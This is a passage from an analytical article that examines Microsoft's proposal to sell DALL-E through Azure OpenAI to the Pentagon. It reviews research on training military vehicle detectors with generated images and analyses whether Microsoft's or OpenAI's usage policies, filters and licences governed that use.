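Experiments with models trained only on generated images mostly support Khlaaf. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) cites two studies in which models trained on images from Stable Diffusion, another image generator, did worse than models trained on real images. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, trained image classifiers only on images from generators released between 2022 and 2025. The classifiers trained on newer generators' images were less accurate on real photographs,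 because the newer generators produced a narrow range of attractive pictures.

Mixed training gives better results, including on tanks. In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) tested a detector on 449 real photographs of 15 kinds of military vehicle, including the Leopard, M1 Abrams and T90 tanks. They adapted an image generator called FLUX with either 8 or 24 real photographs of each kind, then used it to make 150 new pictures per kind. Each score below is an average of three runs, on a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards finding and correctly naming vehicles without false alarms.

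| Training images | 8 real photos per vehicle | 24 real photos per vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Generated only | 48.8 | 57.7 |
| Real and generated | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real and 3D renderings | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| All three | 79.1 | 88.4 |

Generated images helped most when real ones were scarcest, a shortage armies complain about. Ordinary renderings of 3D models helped more, but they require a detailed model of each vehicle. The researchers also found that generators without special adaptation do not reliably draw specific military vehicles correctly. That finding supports Khlaaf's doubts about DALL-E as Microsoft was selling it, but the gains after adaptation count against her claim that extra training would not help.

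Most of the photographs in that study were close-ups. In *Object Fidelity Diffusion for Remote Sensing Image Generation*, Ye, Ma and colleagues (2025) used images taken from above, which are closer to The Intercept's example. They trained their own generator on labeled aerial images and had it place objects according to the existing labels. Doubling the training set with generated images improved their detector's overall score modestly, by 2.2% on one public collection of aerial images and 1.94% on another. On the first collection, scores rose more for some objects of military interest, by 8.3% for airplanes, 7.7% for ships and 4.0% for vehicles.

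Of these recent experiments, only the seabed study used DALL-E itself. Vincent and De Schutter had it add trash to real underwater photographs from five areas, each with fewer than 200 images. Detection improved in four of the five areas, by as much as 96% over training on real images alone. By the usual statistical measures, DALL-E's pictures were less realistic than those from the other two methods they tested. So Khlaaf was right that DALL-E's images can be far from reality, but they may still help train a detector.

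Microsoft's idea was therefore technically plausible in 2023, though unmodified DALL-E 2 would probably have been a poor choice for generating images of tanks. Better accuracy would not resolve Rosen's concern about civilians. Fokkinga and colleagues collected photographs only of military vehicles, so their scores are a poor measure of how often such a detector would mistake a farm truck for a target.

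## Whose rules applied, and what OpenAI's denial covered

Microsoft says a Pentagon office using DALL-E through Azure OpenAI would have had to follow Microsoft's rules rather than OpenAI's. Most of what the two companies have published about the service supports this, so the policy OpenAI cited in its reply probably did not apply to the product in the pitch.

### From OpenAI's model to the Pentagon's contract

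Microsoft told The Intercept in April 2024 that its own usage policies would govern any OpenAI model, including DALL-E, that the Pentagon bought from Microsoft. Microsoft's policies apply because OpenAI licenses the models to Microsoft, which then sells access to its own customers under a separate contract. A July 2024 copy of Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service* places customers under the terms of their Azure subscription and lets Microsoft decide whom to admit at its "sole discretion".

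Microsoft also runs the models itself. Three weeks after OpenAI's reply, Microsoft's technology chief for civilian federal agencies wrote in *Beyond the hype* that Azure OpenAI does not interact with any service OpenAI operates (Cunningham, 2024). OpenAI has no access to customers' prompts or results.

This makes OpenAI's statement that it had "no evidence" of such use much less informative. If a Pentagon office had been generating pictures of tanks on Azure, OpenAI would not have seen the requests, and Microsoft might not have kept them. When Microsoft opened the service to government customers in June 2023, it recommended that they apply to change its data logging, and said it would then store none of their prompts or results. Microsoft would still have had some idea of what they were doing, because customers had to declare their intended uses when they applied.

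Six months before the pitch, Gulis (2023) asked on Microsoft's support forum whether OpenAI's usage policies applied to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. A Microsoft moderator replied to the post, *Do all the OpenAI Usage Policies applicable for Azure OpenAI?*, that the service "has its own usage policies and terms of service". A forum moderator can't settle a point of contract law, and this one did not plainly say no. But Microsoft took the same position with The Intercept a year later, so it did not invent that position in response to the story. OpenAI seems to accept it too, since it told Poulson that he would need to ask Microsoft about "their policies".

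OpenAI could have imposed its own rules on Azure through the licence. The restrictions that the UK competition regulator left out of its published decision may include limits on military use. However, neither company has mentioned any such limits, and OpenAI had an obvious reason to mention them in April 2024.

Microsoft applies some other developers' rules to Azure customers. In a June 2026 copy of its page of terms for particular models, it forbids customers to use Meta's Llama models for activities that risk death or bodily harm, including "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Meta has the right to enforce this itself. Customers who use Grok models must likewise follow the policy of their developer, xAI. The page has no entry for OpenAI. This is unlikely to be an oversight, since the page replaced the list of developers' terms in Microsoft's contracts, according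 to the company's *Summary of Changes* (2026). These documents are too recent to prove what Azure customers agreed to in 2023, but they show that a developer's military ban can apply on Azure if Microsoft writes it into the terms.

### What Microsoft's code prohibited

Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* sets the rules for the service. A copy from July 2024 covers everything customers put into the models or get out of them, and names DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. It does not mention weapons, the military or war.

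Microsoft does prohibit harm in general terms, barring customers from using the service for activities that "significantly harm other individuals, organizations, or society". Taken literally, this would rule out the tank detector, since an army looks for enemy tanks to destroy them, usually with people inside. Microsoft evidently does not take it literally. On a page promoting Azure OpenAI for defense missions, it recommends the service for processing "synthetic satellite imagery and terrain maps", which is close to what Kuhns proposed.

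The more specific clauses would not have been much of an obstacle to the DALL-E proposal:

- **Violent content:** Microsoft prohibits graphic violence, threats and support for terrorism. An aerial view of a tank column is none of these.
- **Human oversight:** An application may not make decisions that could cause physical injury without appropriate human oversight. An officer who reviews each detection before ordering a strike would probably satisfy this.
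- **Declared uses:** Customers may not go beyond the uses they have described to Microsoft. A Pentagon office would have had to declare that it wanted training images for a battle management system, and Microsoft would then have decided whether to approve a use that its own employee had suggested.

The surveillance use listed on the same slide is more likely to break Microsoft's code, which prohibits ongoing surveillance or persistent tracking of a person through personal information without that person's consent. An analyst could use the service to watch a runway, but not to follow an identified man through a city.

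The code in force on October 17, 2023 may have been different. An apparently older copy of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* lists GPT-4 Turbo with Vision, which OpenAI announced that November, so even this version dates from after the pitch. Both this copy and the code that Microsoft introduced in 2025 for all its business AI services have similar general clauses about harm and no rule on weapons or the military. Microsoft could in theory have had a military ban in October 2023 and dropped it soon afterwards, but that would have been strange for a company offering the service to the Space Force.

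### The opt-out for federal customers

A month before the pitch, Kuhns discussed Microsoft's safeguards on the podcast *Data Talk*. Poulson quotes him as saying that Azure OpenAI had guardrails to ensure that nobody used the models "in a malicious or self-harming way". Kuhns added that, because of the nature of many federal customers' work, "Microsoft has agreed to enable an opt-out capability for that." Poulson had this opt-out in mind when he asked OpenAI about its military ban, and OpenAI answered that it offered no opt-outs from its own policies.

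Kuhns was probably talking about software. Azure OpenAI has content filters, which block harmful prompts and results, and abuse monitoring, which helps Microsoft detect misuse. In its June 2023 announcement, Microsoft had already told government customers to apply for changes to the filters and the logging. In 2026 it still offered such changes to customers with a dedicated account team. OpenAI was talking about written rules, which customers have to follow whether or not software checks for violations.

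Both statements can therefore be true. Microsoft could have switched off its filters for an Air Force office without OpenAI exempting anyone from its policy, because the policy did not cover that office.

Microsoft's written rules also remain in force when the filters are off, because the July 2024 code applies "regardless of content filter settings". But Microsoft would have trouble noticing a violation by a customer who had neither filters nor monitoring. The written rules have since become less separate from the software settings. In its 2025 code, Microsoft prohibits customers from identifying people by their faces or voices unless it has approved them for modified filtering or monitoring.

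The opt-out would have made little difference to the DALL-E proposal, because a filter for gore and threats is not meant to block a picture of a tank column. Federal customers more likely wanted the opt-out for text. For example, an analyst summarizing reports of a bombing could easily trigger a violence filter.

Poulson also asked Microsoft whether Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates could opt out in the same way, and got no response. Microsoft refused to tell him whether its military work with Azure OpenAI violated OpenAI's ban. This is a little odd, since the company could have told him what it told The Intercept, that its own policies applied.

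### The Pentagon's experiments in 2023

WIRED reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon had experimented with Azure OpenAI in 2023, while OpenAI still banned military use. According to Gizmodo, a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that the service became available to the U.S. government in 2023 under Microsoft's terms of service. The spokesperson did not say exactly when the Pentagon gained access, but said the service was not approved for top secret work until 2025.

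Gizmodo calls the experiments an apparent workaround. If Microsoft is right about the terms, OpenAI's ban did not apply to Azure customers, so the Pentagon had no rule to work around. The word still fairly describes the result, since the Pentagon could get from Microsoft what OpenAI's policy would have denied it.

Bloomberg had reported the Defense Technical Information Center's plan to experiment, so some of this was public at the time. WIRED's sources said the Pentagon used the models in the same year as the pitch, but Gizmodo's account does not link the experiments to DALL-E or to battle management. The experiments are therefore compatible with Microsoft's statement that it had not begun the work described on the slide.

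### What this means for the reply

Bourgeous wrote that OpenAI's policies prohibit the use of "our tools" to develop or use weapons. OpenAI's current usage policies govern "your use of OpenAI services", and Azure OpenAI is a Microsoft service. If the 2024 policy had the same scope, Bourgeous's statement was accurate about OpenAI's own products but largely irrelevant to the one Kuhns was presenting. Most readers would assume that the prohibition covered DALL-E wherever a customer bought it, so a clearer reply would have added that Microsoft sets the rules for its own customers. OpenAI came close to saying so when it referred Poulson to Microsoft, but readers of The Intercept learned it from Microsoft's statement.

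The same point weakens Poulson's accusation that Microsoft had been pitching violations of OpenAI's ban. If the ban did not cover Azure, Microsoft was free to sell what Kuhns proposed, even though OpenAI forbade its own customers to do it. In that case the pitch was awkward for OpenAI but did not breach its policy.

More broadly, Poulson charges that the arm's-length relationship with Azure OpenAI gives OpenAI money, brand recognition and "plausible deniability for controversial uses". He points out that Microsoft openly sells cloud services to the Pentagon through the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract. But OpenAI seemed to see such work as bad for its brand.

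A more ordinary explanation is that companies often license technology to a larger partner that sells it under its own terms. Microsoft had publicly announced both the arrangement and its extension to government agencies. Data Center Knowledge reported in June 2023 that agencies could use GPT-4 to summarize field reports, among other things. Washington Technology's *OpenAI announces availability across cloud providers* (2026) describes sales to government customers as a routine result of the partnership. Microsoft also sold Azure OpenAI to businesses such as Mattel, so the arrangement was not specifically military.

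Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI set up the partnership to reach military customers discreetly. The arrangement was public, but it was still convenient for OpenAI, which shared in the revenue from Azure OpenAI, could not see what customers did with it, and sent questions about military use to Microsoft. Poulson is right about the effect, though he has not shown that OpenAI intended it. OpenAI could have reduced its deniability by asking Microsoft to apply OpenAI's weapons rule to Azure customers, as Microsoft has since done with Meta's military ban.

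An Associated Press investigation published by Fortune (2025) found that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology "skyrocketed" after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, ten days before Kuhns's talk. The investigation covered AI used to search intelligence and intercepted communications, not to generate images, so it does not contradict OpenAI's denial about the slide. But it shows that a military was using OpenAI's technology in the months around the pitch.

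### OpenAI's defense contracts after April 2024

OpenAI's statement that it had no partnerships with defense agencies "for such purposes" soon no longer described its business. In August 2024, Microsoft and Palantir partnered to offer GPT-4 and other services to U.S. defense and intelligence agencies in classified environments, according to Fortune (2024). In June 2025, OpenAI announced a pilot worth up to $200 million with the CDAO, the Pentagon office whose course had included Microsoft's pitch. In February 2026, it brought a custom version of ChatGPT for unclassified work to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. At the end of that month, it agreed to deploy its models in classified environments.

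All of this happened after the reply, so it shows that OpenAI changed its position, not that the reply was false. OpenAI says its approach evolved because AI capabilities, safeguards and global threats changed. The change was also partly commercial. OpenAI (2025) announced that, under a revised agreement with Microsoft, it "can now" sell API access to U.S. national security customers on any cloud, which suggests that its contract with Microsoft had previously limited such sales.

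To show that the reply was false when Bourgeous sent it, someone would need evidence from before April 10, 2024. Any of these would be enough: an agreement between OpenAI and a defense agency for battle management, a record of OpenAI staff discussing the slide's proposals with a defense agency, or proof that OpenAI knew of battle management work on Azure. The 2023 experiments would count only if they involved battle management and OpenAI knew about it.

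OpenAI has also come to trust usage policies less. In April 2024, the only safeguard against weapons use that it mentioned was its own usage policy. When it later announced the classified agreement, it criticized other AI companies for relying on usage policies as their main safeguard in national security work.

### The 2026 rule on intermediaries

A rule OpenAI published on October 21, 2026 seems at first to close the gap. Since November 20, anyone operating a service that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models has needed OpenAI's prior review and approval. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) notes that an app does not need approval merely because it uses a model to power its own features. Sina's *OpenAI更新使用政策，模型路由器、AI网关提供访问权限前需经审批* (2026) says the rule targets model routers and AI gateways, which pass customers' requests to AI models,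 and that these partners must adopt safeguards consistent with OpenAI's standards.

Azure OpenAI fits the description, since it gives Microsoft's customers direct access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI neither names Microsoft in the rule nor exempts it. But the rule is part of a policy for people who use OpenAI's services, while Microsoft hosts the models itself under a licence that Microsoft says runs through 2032. OpenAI probably can't add a condition to that licence by changing a policy on its website, unless the unpublished terms allow it. OpenAI could also treat the licence as approval already given.

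Even if the rule applies to Microsoft, it requires OpenAI's approval of Microsoft, not of each Microsoft customer. OpenAI could make its weapons rule a condition of approval, but the policy does not commit OpenAI to doing so.

OpenAI's requirement that customers get approval for national security uses has the same limit. The Pentagon would need that approval to generate pictures of tanks with a model it bought from OpenAI. If it used the same model through Azure, Microsoft would probably still decide whether to allow that use.
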